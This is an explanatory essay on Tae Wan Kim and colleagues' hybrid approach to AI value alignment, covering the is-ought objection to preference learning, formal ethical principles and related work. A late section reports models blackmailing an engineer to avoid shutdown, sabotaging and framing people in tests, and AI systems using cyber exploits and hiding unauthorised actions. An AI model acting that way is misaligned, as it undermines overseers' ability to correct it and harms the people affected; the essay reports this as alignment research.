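# Tae Wan Kim's hybrid approach to AI value alignment

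## Kim's argument against learning values only from behaviour

Value alignment means making AI systems act in accordance with values. Much of the technical work on it trains systems to learn those values from people's choices, ratings or recorded behaviour. Tae Wan Kim, a business ethicist, argues that this cannot be enough, because facts about what people do or prefer never establish by themselves what anyone ought to do. A machine that has learned only such facts has therefore not learned ethics. His hybrid approach takes its principles from moral philosophy and uses observation to supply the facts that those principles make relevant.

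Kim earned his doctorate at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School in 2012, with a dissertation on workplace civility from a Confucian standpoint. He went straight to Carnegie Mellon University, where the Tepper School of Business listed him in November 2026 as Associate Professor of Business Ethics. Wharton's *Ethics & Legal Studies Doctoral Program Career Placement* lists Thomas Donaldson, his later co-author, as a member of his dissertation committee. Donaldson, now emeritus at Wharton, co-founded the Society for Business Ethics. The third author, John Hooker, is an emeritus professor at Tepper who worked in both ethics and operations research (the mathematics of planning and optimisation), which helps explain the amount of logic in the papers.

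Hooker and Kim first wrote three ethical principles in logical notation in 2018. That same year, *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence* (Kim, Donaldson and Hooker, 2018) argued against learning values only by imitation. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (Kim, Donaldson and Hooker, 2019) combined that argument with the formal principles, and *Taking Principles Seriously* (Kim, Hooker and Donaldson, 2021) reworked both and added an argument about the limits of neural networks.

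### Two meanings of "value"

In 2015 Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark wrote that an AI system might infer people's preferences by watching them, or might take its inspiration from the way humans acquire ethical values. Kim and colleagues see these as two different projects, because "value" can mean either something a person happens to prefer or an ethical principle that someone can defend with reasons. Watching motorists drive can reveal what they prefer, but no amount of watching can show whether those preferences are fair to cyclists.

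The standard technique for learning values in the first sense is inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning a programmer specifies a reward, a number that the system receives as it acts, and the system learns by trial and error to collect as much of it as possible. The inverse method runs this backwards. The system receives a record of behaviour, assumes that the behaviour was the best way of pursuing some reward, and searches for the reward. Write V(π, R) for the total that a way of behaving π can expect to earn under reward R. If people behave in the way π*, the system looks for an R such that

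V(π*, R) ≥ V(π, R) for every alternative π.

Many rewards pass this test. A reward of zero everywhere passes because all behaviour then scores the same. Iason Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, lists this as a practical weakness of the method and adds that overcoming it may require controversial assumptions about human rationality.

Kim's objection would hold even if the technical problems were solved. A machine that recovered exactly the reward that motivates a person would have a perfect model of what that person wants, but the model wouldn't show whether the person should want it.

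The 2018 paper calls the two approaches mimetic and anchored alignment. Mimetic alignment imitates human activity that bears on values, including preferences, survey answers, patterns in large behavioural datasets, and what people say about right and wrong. Anchored alignment ties the machine's behaviour to things that are valuable for their own sake, such as honesty, fairness or health, unlike money, which is valuable only for what it brings. Programming a machine to be honest, with the exceptions that moral philosophers usually allow, is anchored alignment, while making it as honest as the average person is mimetic. Kim and colleagues call an anchored system hybrid if it also relies partly on imitation. The later papers make the same distinction without using the words "mimetic" and "anchored".

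### From "is" to "ought"

The argument rests on David Hume's idea that facts alone entail no conclusion about what anyone should do. Kim and his co-authors call the attempt to draw such a conclusion from facts alone the "naturalistic fallacy", a phrase from the philosopher G. E. Moore in 1903. Philosophers dispute how much Hume's thesis covers, so Kim and his co-authors adopt a modest wording by Daniel Singer: "There are no valid arguments from non-normative premises to a relevantly normative conclusion". A normative statement guides or judges action ("lying is wrong"), while a descriptive one reports how things are. "Many people find bluffing to be okay" is descriptive, even though it is about morals.

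Laid out in steps, the argument against purely learned values runs as follows.

1. A system that learns only by observation has only descriptive premises: what people did, chose or said.
2. No valid argument leads from such premises to a relevantly normative conclusion.
3. So nothing the system has learned can justify a conclusion about what anyone ought to do.
4. Alignment with values in the ethical sense requires conclusions of that kind.
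5. So it requires at least one normative premise that does not come from observation.

In 2019 Kim and colleagues illustrated the second step with the argument that dishonesty is ethical because few people are honest. They object to the inference, whatever one thinks of the conclusion. The premise is only about how many people are honest, and a valid argument cannot draw an ethical conclusion from premises that contain nothing about right or wrong. Arguing that honesty is ethical because few people are honest would fail for the same reason.

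The 2018 paper also has a formal version, adapted from the philosophers Woods and Maguire. Let p be the full set of premises offered for a conclusion c. Write Np for "p contains a normative statement", Nc for "c is normative" and Gc for "p fully grounds c". Then, for every such pair,

(Nc ∧ Gc) → Np, and therefore ¬Np → (¬Nc ∨ ¬Gc).

If an argument's premises contain nothing normative, either its conclusion is not normative or the premises do not support the normative part. The clause about grounding is needed because a valid argument can have a moral term in its conclusion that its premises do not support. For example, one may validly infer "either not everyone tells the truth or deception is ethical" from "few people tell the truth", because a true statement stays true when one adds "or" and another statement to it. But the premise supports only the first half of that conclusion, and the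 inference would be valid with any other statement as the second half.

Kim and colleagues grant that a normative conclusion follows if the premise "machines ought to have our values" is added to the facts about what we value, but they dispute that premise. Most people cheat a little, according to the behavioural research they cite, and a machine that copied the cheating would do harm. They also think the premise defeats itself, since people do not want for themselves all the values they observe in others. A year later they pointed to societies that practised and condoned slavery. Trainers could shield a machine from conduct they disapprove of, but then the machine's norms would come from the trainers' principles, which somebody has to state and defend. In the 2021 paper, Kim and colleagues also ask which facts show that machines ought to imitate us. By the original argument none can, because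 that claim is itself normative.

These replies are not equally strong. The evidence about cheating counts against a crude version of the premise that few designers would defend. If the premise is changed to "machines ought to help people get what they would want on reflection", the cheating no longer matters much. The charge of self-defeat weakens in the same way, because a system could also learn which of their neighbours' values people reject. Only the demand for justification remains however the premise is revised, and it applies to both sides. A designer who relies on reflective preferences needs to argue for them, and Kim needs to argue for the three deontological principles (rules drawn from what consistent reasons for acting require) that he would use instead. The is-ought argument establishes that a moral premise has to come from somewhere other than the data, but not which premise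 it should be.

### The systems the authors examined

The 2018 and 2019 papers examine several systems to see whether their designers commit the fallacy, and the verdicts are more mixed than the general argument would suggest.

Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned to converse from Twitter users. Some users sent it racist and misogynistic messages, it began to reply in kind, and Microsoft immediately shut it down. Kim and his co-authors treat this as a case of pure imitation. They also cite Amazon's recruitment software. Amazon worked for four years on a program to identify promising job applicants and stopped in 2018, when it realised that the mostly male data had skewed the predictions. Both cases show what goes wrong when a system copies people indiscriminately, but they are weaker as examples of a fallacy. A chatbot draws no moral inferences, and nobody at Microsoft argued that abuse was right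 because users were abusive. If there is a fallacy, it is in the designer's justification for trusting the output.

Johnson and Kuipers built a robotic wheelchair that behaved well by observing that pedestrians keep to the right and doing the same. Kim and colleagues remark that the same method might have produced a "demon wheelchair" on a crowded New York pavement. It worked because the engineers had picked a place where people walk considerately. That choice already applied an ethical standard, so the wheelchair avoids the fallacy. Kim and colleagues still object that the standard appears only in the choice of what the wheelchair would see, not in the system itself, and so gives no general method for combining principles with observation.

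Moral Machine, a website of the MIT Media Lab, asks visitors whom a self-driving car should spare when it cannot spare everyone. It has gathered over 30 million answers from more than 180 countries, and two research groups have used them for different purposes. R. Kim (a different Kim) and colleagues built a statistical model of how people decide such cases. They assumed that respondents weigh up the victims, inferred how much weight each respondent gives to traits such as being young or female, and combined the individual results into a distribution for each region. Using the model to describe regional opinion involves no fallacy, but using it to design cars would build in whatever prejudice a region holds. The website's designers left race and ethnicity out of the scenarios, but Tae Wan Kim and his co-authors reply that this was itself an ethical choice. The resulting value system is inaccurate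 as anthropology, because it omits real prejudice, and untested as ethics, because the other preferences were included without being examined.

Noothigattu and colleagues went further and treated the answers as votes. Their system uses a Borda count, in which each voter ranks the options, an option earns points for its place in each ranking, and the highest total wins. In 2018, Kim and colleagues classed this as hybrid alignment, because the aim of maximising overall utility is a normative idea. They set out the reasoning as follows: people gave the most points to saving the passenger; the option with the most points is the right thing to do; therefore saving the passenger is right. The argument is valid, so whether it succeeds depends on the second premise. Kim and colleagues challenge that premise by citing the Pennsylvania constitutional convention of 1837–38, which voted 77 to 45 to deny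 Black men the vote. By 2019 they had taken a firmer position, and doubted that any method of adding up preferences could escape the fallacy. Part of their reason is that "utility" changes meaning within the argument. Classical utilitarians use it for something good in itself, such as happiness, whereas in the voting model it only records what people prefer, and people may prefer things out of prejudice. Noothigattu and colleagues were careful to claim only that their system makes "credible" decisions.

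Susan and Michael Anderson trained a system on the judgements of professional ethicists using inductive logic programming, which searches for general rules that fit a set of judged examples. They justified this approach by appealing to the philosopher W. D. Ross, who held that the convictions of thoughtful, educated people are to ethics what sense perceptions are to science. Kim and colleagues consider two readings of this appeal. The Andersons may merely assume that experts' intuitions tend to be correct, but nobody can check that factual claim without already knowing the correct principles, in which case one might as well start from the principles. Or they may accept Ross's whole theory, on which rightness is a non-natural property that careful reflection can detect. This second reading involves no fallacy, but it relies on a mysterious property and provides no procedure for the many cases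 in which careful experts disagree.

The first half of this dilemma reaches its conclusion too quickly. An engineer who has checked a thermometer at the freezing and boiling points of water trusts it in between. Somebody could likewise check ethicists' judgments against principles in clear cases and rely on the ethicists in unclear ones. Evidence that the ethicists' judgment is unreliable would undermine that plan.

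### Why better data does not help

Kim and his co-authors think there is such evidence. Psychologists use the term bounded ethicality for cases in which unconscious influences lead people to act against their own moral beliefs. An employer who sincerely believes in equal treatment may still mark down applicants from some groups. Auditors and others with money at stake fail to notice misconduct they would profit from overlooking. The 2018 paper adds that people think worse of an act when they dislike its outcome, and that people who have cheated tend to forget the details. A designer cannot simply collect data from unbiased people, because biased people do not know that they are biased and the designer would need a moral standard to tell who is.

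In 2021, Kim and colleagues cited a series of experiments in which irrelevant factors swayed professional philosophers' verdicts on moral cases about as much as other people's. They concluded that using machine learning to supply the standard for vetting its own training data would be circular.

The circularity is real, but the psychological findings count against some kinds of data more than others. Bounded ethicality is a gap between what people do and what they believe on reflection, so it makes behaviour a worse source of values than considered belief. A designer could respond by collecting people's considered beliefs instead. The experiments on philosophers partly weaken this response. They show that quick verdicts on particular cases are unstable, but they don't show that all considered moral belief is unstable.

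### Neural networks and rules

The 2021 paper's second argument, about what neural networks can do, starts from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between System 1, which is fast, intuitive and opaque, and System 2, which is slow, explicit and logical. Kim and colleagues liken machine learning to System 1. They cite studies in which unethical decisions were associated with intuitive thinking and slower thinking often led to better decisions, and they infer that alignment by machine learning may be inherently prone to unethical decisions.

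Kim and his coauthors also raise the systematicity challenge, which Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn posed to neural networks in 1988. A person who can think "Mary loves John" can also think "John loves Mary", because thought combines parts according to rules. A network that only learns associations is not guaranteed to have this ability. Moral reasoning is also systematic. Someone who can judge that it is wrong for Jane to lie gratuitously to Mary can also judge that it is wrong for Mary to lie gratuitously to Jane, by applying the same rule to both cases. Kim and his coauthors do not try to settle the debate, but they broadly side with Paul Smolensky, who proposed in 1988 that networks should handle perception and intuition while symbolic systems handle formal, rule-like knowledge.

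In 2021 it was respectable to hold that neural networks could only associate and had no command of structure. One of the papers Kim and his co-authors cite, a 2018 study by Lake and Baroni of the recurrent networks then in use, is titled *Still Not Systematic After All These Years*. The position looks much weaker now. By late 2026 neural models write mathematical proofs that proof-checking software accepts, and such software accepts a proof only if every step follows by an explicit rule. A system that could only associate could not write such proofs. One might reply that the checker is itself symbolic, so that the two together form a hybrid of the kind Smolensky had in mind. The checker does guarantee that the proof is valid, but the network writes the proof, and doing so requires the command of structure it was said to lack. One might also reply that the network has come to implement rules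 internally. That may be so, but then networks can learn to use rules, and the objection to building alignment on them no longer holds.

The comparison with System 1 was always the weaker part of the argument. Studies finding that people make worse decisions when they rely on intuition don't show that software does too, even if both are fast and opaque. Opacity is still a problem, because a network's answer may be readable but not reveal how the network reached it.

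None of this affects the is-ought argument, which is about logical validity and so applies to any reasoner, however it is built. A flawless theorem prover given the complete record of human conduct but no moral premise would derive no obligation, because any such derivation would be invalid.

### Fair principles instead of true ones

Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, independently argues that AI cannot become ethical just by learning from people's existing choices, because people can be mistaken. He then considers what a designer might align a system with: instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, the preferences a person would have if rational and informed, interests, and values. His case against revealed preferences is fuller than Kim's. People want things that harm them, and they have wishes, some of them malicious, about how others should live. Deprived people learn to want less,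 so a machine that served their preferences would perpetuate their deprivation. A designer who idealises people's preferences is no longer using a purely empirical method, because idealising them means filtering what people actually chose.

Kim wants principles with an independent justification in ethical theory, whereas Gabriel denies that the task is to find the true moral theory. Gabriel argues that every leading candidate either has implications that seem plainly wrong in some cases or leaves too much undecided. Even if someone found the true theory, reasonable people would still disagree, a point he takes from John Rawls, and building one doctrine into a powerful technology would impose it on everybody else. He therefore looks for principles that people with different moral outlooks could each endorse, and considers three ways to reach them. Designers could start from existing common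 ground, such as human rights, ask which rules people would choose without knowing their own beliefs or place in society, or use voting and public deliberation.

The 2021 paper does not discuss Gabriel's, which was published four months earlier, but Kim could object that people's endorsement of a principle is just another fact about them, and that majorities have endorsed terrible things. Gabriel's argument, however, starts from a normative premise, that people are free and equal and nobody may simply impose values on others, so he does not commit the fallacy of deriving values from facts alone. He also says that wide support within a society does not excuse oppressive practices. Kim thinks a principle binds because an agent who rejects it is inconsistent, regardless of who else agrees, while Gabriel thinks a principle that will govern everyone must be one they could accept. Kim's view is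 more open to objection on politics, since a sound derivation that half the world rejects does not settle who may build the principle into AI. Gabriel's is more open to objection where people agree on little, and he concedes that talk of a global consensus on AI may be premature.

### Preference-based alignment since 2021

The method Kim criticised has since become the usual way to train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of outputs and the developer trains the model to produce the kind they favour. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers on value alignment and found that 79% don't define "values", 82% use preferences as a stand-in for them, and only 9% start from principles. The sample is biased towards preferences because it consists of papers that cite four well-known works on preference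 training and similar topics. The researchers reading the papers also agreed only 75% of the time on whether a paper defines values, which is not far above chance. Despite these limits, the findings show that the ambiguity Kim described persists.

Kim's main argument also appears in *The Specification Trap* (2025), which applies the is-ought gap to human feedback and inverse reinforcement learning. The paper argues that more data about what people chose will not reveal what they ought to have chosen. It extends this objection to Constitutional AI, in which a developer trains a model against written principles, because the training signal is still a fact about whether the output matches the instruction. By Kim's standards, that goes too far, since the written principle supplies the norm and checking for a match is the kind of factual work he assigns to observation. He would ask instead whether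 anyone has justified the principle.

*Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) supports Kim's argument by drawing on economics. Economists have long tried to correct preference data, for example by excluding choices made under addiction, and each correction relies on a normative concept from outside the preferences. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds a difficulty that Kim did not raise. People form some of their preferences while using the system, so a machine can score well by changing what they want, and a measure of satisfied preferences will not reveal this. *Position* (2026) rejects alignment with aggregated preferences and proposes to aim at what people aspire to when they reflect. That is a better target, but it is still a fact about people, so Kim's question of why it should be binding still applies.

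The most serious challenge to Kim's description of the field comes from a 2025 argument by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, which *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) summarises. They say that annotators comparing two answers mostly judge whether each is good of its kind, by criteria that fit the context, rather than report what they themselves want. If so, human feedback already aligns models with normative standards, and Kim misdescribes it in step 1 of his argument. On this view, norms were in the data from the start, though nobody had defended them or, in many cases, written them down.

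Writing principles down would not be enough either. Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, cites findings that in a substantial share of preference-labelling cases the stated principles conflict or favour neither answer, so someone has to interpret them. This applies to Kim at least as much as to the developers he criticises, because his approach needs principles that give a definite test for a particular action.

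## How ethical principles and observed facts are combined

Kim and colleagues get a definite test by assessing an action together with the agent's reasons for it. They write both as an action plan, a conditional of the form "if these reasons apply, do this". They then use an ethical principle to derive a test proposition, a statement that must be true if the plan is to be ethical. The last step is to check whether the proposition is true by asking people, observing them or applying machine learning to data about them. Because the moral premise comes from the principle, the method does not derive an "ought" from an "is".

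*Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics* (Hooker and Kim, 2018) bases this structure on a theory of action. All human behaviour has physical causes, but actions are behaviour the agent has reasons for, so a theft is an action and a sneeze is not. The reasons need not be good, but the agent must regard them as jointly sufficient and individually necessary. Programmers already write machine instructions in this if-then form. Hooker and Kim treat the programmer, not the machine, as the agent, and ask which rules a programmer could ethically put into the machine.

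### From the universality of reason to a formula

The generalization principle rests on the universality of reason, the premise that whether reasons justify an action does not depend on who has them. Suppose a shopper thinks certain reasons justify an action she is about to take. Those reasons then justify the same action for everyone to whom they apply, so she is in effect choosing a policy for all those people. Her reasons must therefore still hold if everyone follows the policy. Otherwise, she is relying on other people not to do what she considers them justified in doing.

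The step from "everyone would be justified" to "suppose everyone does it" needs more argument. The shopper could grant that anybody with her reasons would be justified and still know that few people will act on them. Kim and colleagues refer readers to Kantian philosophers such as Onora O'Neill for the argument, and in 2021 they said that they were not defending their principles, only showing how such principles could work with observation. That is a reasonable limit for a paper about method, but it means that they rely on other writers for the kind of justification they demand from other designers.

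For an action plan C(a) ⇒ₐ A(a), the principle requires that

◇ₐP(∀x(C(x) ⇒ₓ A(x)) ∧ C(a) ∧ A(a)).

Here a is the agent, C(a) means that the reasons apply to a, and A(a) means that a performs the action. The arrow ⇒ₐ means that a regards the reasons as justifying the action, which is different from logical implication, and ⇒ₓ means the same for agent x. The sign ∀x means "for every agent x", ∧ means "and", P means "it is physically possible that", and ◇ₐ means "a can rationally believe that". The whole formula means that agent a can rationally believe that it is physically possible for every agent to take reasons C to justify action A while those reasons apply to a and a does A. The test is lenient in that the agent doesn't have to show that this situation is possible. The plan fails only if rationality requires her to deny that it is.

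### The stolen watch

A shopper sees watches on open display and steals one. She has two reasons: she would like an item on display (C₁), and she can get away with stealing it (C₂). The plan mentions an item, not a watch, because her justification doesn't depend on the item being a watch. Putting the plan into the formula gives the test proposition that she can rationally believe it possible that everyone who wants an item and can get away with stealing it does so, and that she still wants one, can still get away with it, and steals it.

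The reasoning up to this point is entirely ethical. Whether the proposition is true depends on how shops would respond to widespread theft, which Kim and his co-authors suggest finding out by asking shop owners. The owners would presumably lock up their stock and install security systems. C₂ would then no longer hold, so the proposition is false and the theft is unethical. The owners only need to predict how shops would respond, without judging whether stealing is wrong.

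Taken literally, however, the formula does not give this result. It would be foolish for shop owners to keep leaving watches in open cases while everyone stole them, but it would be physically possible. To rule out the theft, P has to mean something like "possible, given how people would react". Yet in a braking example for their third principle, respect for autonomy, Kim and his coauthors count an outcome as possible "even if this is improbable". They say that they are only borrowing logical notation and do not need a formal semantics, which would fix exactly when each formula is true. The theft example suggests that they do need one, because the verdict depends on which sense of "possible" they intend.

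### How general the reasons must be

An agent could try to pass the test by describing her reasons very narrowly. Hooker and Kim discuss an ambulance driver who has no patient on board and uses the siren to get through traffic. His reasons are that he is late for an appointment with his boss, the traffic will delay him unless he uses the siren, and he can get away with it. This plan passes because such circumstances are rare. Even if every driver in them used the siren, people in the city would hardly notice, and he could still get away with it.

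Hooker and Kim reply that these are probably not his real reasons. If he would also use the siren when late to collect his children from day care, or has no particular reason to treat the two cases differently, his reason is that it is really important to be on time. A plan to use the siren for that reason fails because, if every ambulance driver did so, the city would start monitoring them and he could no longer get away with it. Hooker and Kim therefore require the reasons to be as general as possible while still describing the agent's thinking. In formal terms, if C ⇒ A is an agent's action plan and C′ is a strictly narrower set of conditions, then C′ ⇒ A is not an action plan.

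The later papers use a simpler plan, in which an ambulance uses its siren and lights if they would get it there sooner. If the plan is made universal, every ambulance does this on every trip, and the plan fails if motorists would then ignore sirens. Adding the condition "and there is a medical emergency" would fix this. The condition is legitimate if the designer really would keep the siren off in all other cases, whereas the driver's mention of his boss was a pretext.

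The requirement works only if somebody knows what the agent would do in other cases. It also allows odd reasons if they are sincere. A driver who is terrified of his boss, and would misuse the siren only for him, passes the test although he endangers other road users just as much. Software makes one check easier because an inspector can read all the rules together. Separate rules for the boss, the day care and the dentist would reveal the general reason behind them, but a single narrow rule would not.

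Some harmless plans fail as well. Suppose someone shops on Tuesday mornings because the shop is empty then. If everyone who likes an empty shop came on Tuesday mornings, it would be full, so the plan fails just as the theft does. Restating the plan as "shop whenever it is quietest" may fix this, since customers would then spread out over the week. That repair is sensible, but it makes the verdict depend on how the plan is described before the formula is applied, and Hooker and Kim leave that choice to human beings.

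### A logic that leaves circumstances out

Olson (2026), in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, deals with tailored reasons by leaving circumstances out of the plan. The paper formalizes Kant's instruction to act only on a maxim, or principle of action, that one could will as a universal law. Every maxim in Olson's logic has the form "I will do this action for this purpose". A fixed procedure replaces named individuals with variables, so nobody can protect a plan by restricting it to one particular victim. A maxim is impermissible if a contradiction follows from two assumptions: the agent wills that everyone with the purpose performs the action, and she wills to act on the maxim herself.

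Unlike Hooker and Kim, Olson supplies rules of inference and works through three proofs. The proofs rule out borrowing travel money on a false promise to repay it, murdering a rival for a job, and never helping anyone in order to have more leisure. Writing them out makes their assumptions easy to inspect, and one assumption in the first proof is too strong. Olson assumes that people believe promises to repay only if nobody in their world makes false ones. The borrower's own false promise would then make every such promise unbelievable, so the contradiction follows without universalising anything. Olson acknowledges that promising survives occasional breaches and plans to add quantifiers such as "few" and "most".

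Leaving out circumstances does not end the tailoring either, because an agent can still choose how to describe the action. Olson's example is a murderer who says she "destroys a collection of cells", which is true and might pass the test. Olson concedes that finding the proper description probably still takes moral judgment. The paper does not cite Hooker and Kim, and it treats formalizing Kant's first formulation as an open problem apart from a 2022 paper by Singh. Hooker and Kim had published their formula in 2018, though it was a condition in logical notation, without rules for proving anything from it.

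### Comparing the permitted actions

The second principle is utilitarian, with two restrictions. The agent must choose an action that she can rationally believe will produce at least as much total expected utility as any alternative, so bad luck does not make a reasonable choice wrong. And the only alternatives that count are those that pass the generalization and autonomy tests. In symbols, with the conditions C held fixed and B standing for any action the agent might take instead:

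◇ₐ∀B(E(B) → u(A) ≥ u(B)).

An agent can rationally believe that action A has at least as much utility as any action B that is available under conditions C and passes the other tests.

Kim and his co-authors apply this to a driver on a side street who wants to join a busy main road. Drivers in some countries consider it wrong to pull out without waiting for a gap, but in others it is acceptable because drivers on the main road expect it and make room. In the invented figures below, the time saved is valued at 2 units of utility and the harm of a crash at 1,000.

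| | Drivers do not expect it | Drivers expect it |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from pulling out at once | 2 | 2 |
| Chance of a crash | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Expected loss from a crash | 10 | 0.1 |
| Net utility of pulling out | −8 | 1.9 |
| Net utility of waiting | 0 | 0 |

Pulling out fails the test in the first location and passes it in the second. Local opinion changed the result only by changing the chance of a crash. If drivers somewhere told a survey that pulling out was acceptable but didn't brake for anyone who did it, the chance of a crash would stay at 1 in 100 and the plan would still fail. If the driver could clear the road with a fake siren, for a gain of 5, that option would not enter the comparison, because faking a siren to save time is not generalizable.

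The same reasoning can lead to different rules for people and machines. Kim and his co-authors cite evidence that people may expect robots to follow different norms from humans. A manoeuvre that is safe for a human driver might therefore be dangerous for a driverless car, because nobody expects the car to attempt it.

The claim that observation settles the test proposition is less convincing here than in the watch case. Surveys and accident records can be used to estimate the chance of a crash, but not to establish that a crash is 500 times as bad as the delay. Kim and his co-authors define utility as what an agent is rationally committed to valuing. That definition rules out inferring the weights from people's choices, but it doesn't provide any others. They also assume that choosing by total utility is close enough to the rational choice for many practical purposes, though they note that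 one might instead give priority to whoever is worst off.

### Earlier hybrids

Wendell Wallach, Colin Allen and their co-authors had already recommended combining a top-down approach, which installs principles in a machine, with a bottom-up one, in which the machine learns norms from experience. Kim and his co-authors objected in 2019 that this explains how to teach a machine norms but not what justifies them. A machine might acquire a norm through simulated evolution, but the fact that the norm evolved doesn't make it right, and to infer otherwise is a fallacy. By 2021 they had softened the objection and accepted that bottom-up learning avoids this fallacy if principles validate what the machine learns, though in their own method learning plays no part in justifying norms.

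Thomas Arnold, Daniel Kasenberg and Matthias Scheutz proposed using explicit ethical rules to constrain what a machine learns from observing behaviour. Kim and his co-authors appear to contradict themselves on whether they do the same. In 2019 they wrote that principles "are not constraints on what is learned from observation", but in 2021 they wrote that they were following Arnold's path "by developing deontological principles as constraints". Their procedure hardly changed, however, and in both papers the principles restrict action plans while learning supplies facts. In both, they also worried that if a machine still learns norms within the constraints, as in Arnold's version, it has again taken its values from behaviour.

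### Rules in the machine

Kim and his co-authors concluded in 2021 that the part of an AI system that makes ethically relevant decisions must be rule-based, because it must consist of action plans. They pointed out that an ordinary car already runs on more than 100,000 lines of code, and that many driverless-car companies had moved back towards hand-written rules. The number of lines shows that engineers can maintain large programs, but not that anyone can write down in advance the morally relevant features of every traffic situation. Kim and his co-authors also weakened their claim that this part must be rule-based by suggesting that engineers could extract approximate rules from a neural network and test those. Approximate rules are most likely to go wrong in unusual cases, which are often the ones where ethics matters.

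None of these papers reports a working system. In 2018 Hooker and Kim proposed an "ethical blocks world" as a next step, a toy environment in which every agent has exact action plans and ethical assessment is pure computation. Hooker returned to the design in *Declarative Ethics for AI Systems*, a position paper in the workshop volume *Integrating Reasoning Systems for Trustworthy AI* (2024). Here the machine contains only production rules, instructions of the form "under these conditions, do this". A separate metasystem derives the test propositions and evaluates them offline, using evidence from machine learning, so the machine does no moral reasoning while it is driving. Hooker also drops the word "physically" from the definition of P and ties rational belief to the available evidence, which fits the watch example better.

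In the same paper, Hooker answers a frequent question about exceptions. Rules such as "don't use the siren to save time" seem to need a logic in which new information can cancel an earlier conclusion. Hooker replies that the principles apply to an action together with its rationale, never to the action alone, and that the rationale can include as much context as necessary. This handles exceptions that the designer has thought of, but it also allows the tailoring that led Olson to keep context out. The more conditions a rule may contain, the easier it is to write one that applies too rarely to fail.

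### Models trained on written principles

Developers of language models have tried to teach principles to neural networks directly. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to correct a fault in Anthropic's Claude models, which sometimes blackmailed an engineer in fictional test scenarios to avoid being shut down. They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting similar temptations. Its average rate of misconduct in tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also showed the assistant reasoning about its values, the rate fell to about 3%.

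Another dataset worked better still, although it looked much less like the tests. In it, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice in line with Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Training on 3 million tokens (word fragments) of this material matched the result of training on about 85 million tokens of the earlier kind. It was crucial that Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution more closely; without that step, the rate was 19%. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) tested the same idea on small models and also found that behaviour transfers better when training includes the reason for it.

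These results support Kim's emphasis on reasons and count against his claim that the deciding part must be rule-based. According to *Living constitutions* (2026), the constitution forbids a few things outright, such as helping with weapons of mass destruction, but otherwise favors good judgment over rigid rules and gives an argument for every value. However, this training cannot provide a verdict on a plan before the system acts. Kutasov and his colleagues measured how often a model misbehaved in particular tests, and they say they cannot rule out harmful conduct in situations those tests miss.

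Other evidence suggests that such situations are a serious concern. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) reports that Claude and other AI systems have used cyber exploits against real people and systems and have tried to cover up unauthorised actions. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that two versions of a model, one given extra training on documents about well-behaved AI and the other on documents about badly behaved AI, scored about the same on realistic chat and agent tests. A rule base would have its own problem transferring to new situations, because a rule about emergencies is useless unless the system recognises an emergency, and Kim and his co-authors leave recognition to neural networks.

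Anthropic has proposed that training on examples of good conduct can fail to carry over to new situations because the examples fit more than one principle, so a model may learn a different principle from the one its trainers intended. The ambulance driver's conduct on one trip is ambiguous in the same way, since it fits both "late for my boss" and "it is important to be on time". Kim's method requires someone to state which reason is meant, and language models might now help. *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) describes a way to train a model to reason about whatever written principles it is given at the time of use, including ones absent from its training. Such a model could draft the action plans and test propositions that Hooker and Kim left to people, although someone would still have to check that the system acts on the reasons in the draft.

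## Autonomy in people and in machines

Hooker and Kim introduced their third principle, respect for autonomy, partly because they disliked how Susan and Michael Anderson's system handles patients' choices. In one of the Andersons' cases, a patient refuses to take a medicine at the prescribed time, and a machine has to decide whether to notify a supervisor. The medicine would make her slightly more comfortable, and missing it would do no harm. The Andersons consider the duties to avoid harm, do good and respect autonomy. Hooker and Kim suppose that notifying scores (0, 1, −2) on these duties and keeping quiet scores (0, −1, 2). The totals are −1 and 1, so the machine keeps quiet, the answer the Andersons take from biomedical ethicists.

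Hooker and Kim then imagine a company that can raise its share price by giving false evidence that sends a manager to prison for a fraud she didn't commit. If ten thousand shareholders gain one unit each, the penalty for violating her autonomy must be about 10,001 to protect her. With a single shareholder, a penalty of 2 would be enough. Hooker and Kim see no reason why the value of her autonomy should depend on how many people would profit from violating it.

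This is a good objection to adding up scores, but the Andersons' program instead learned that a healthcare worker should challenge a patient's decision if it isn't fully autonomous and accepting it would either do harm or sacrifice a large benefit. Under that rule, no benefit is large enough to justify challenging a fully autonomous decision. The Andersons therefore already had something like the veto that Hooker and Kim wanted, though only for patients' decisions about their own care.

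### A condition instead of a weight

Hooker and Kim require every action plan to respect autonomy. Kim and colleagues wrote in 2021 that an agent should not adopt a plan if she is rationally obliged to believe that it conflicts with another agent's ethical action plan, unless the other agent has given informed consent. Murder, enslavement and serious injury are the extreme violations because each blocks a great many plans.

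The argument again relies on the universality of reason. Suppose Ann violates Ben's autonomy for certain reasons. Ben could conceivably have the same reasons for violating hers, and Ann must then accept that those reasons would justify him. She has therefore endorsed being stopped from doing what she decides to do, which Kim and his co-authors consider a contradiction.

The last step is doubtful. A runner who tries to win a race accepts that her rivals are justified in trying to beat her, but she has not decided to lose. To get a contradiction, Kim would have to show that accepting someone's action as justified means willing that it succeed. Hooker and Kim argued in 2018 instead that whoever acts for a reason lays down a rule for all agents, and that such rules are rational only if none interferes with another. Competition is a problem for this argument too, because "try to win" seems a rational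 rule for everyone in a race.

To apply the principle, one needs to know when two plans conflict. Write C₁ and A₁ for agent a's reasons and action, and C₂ and A₂ for agent b's. In the 2019 notation of Kim and colleagues, a's plan is consistent with b's when

◇ₐP(A₁ ∧ A₂) ∨ ¬□ₐP(C₁ ∧ C₂).

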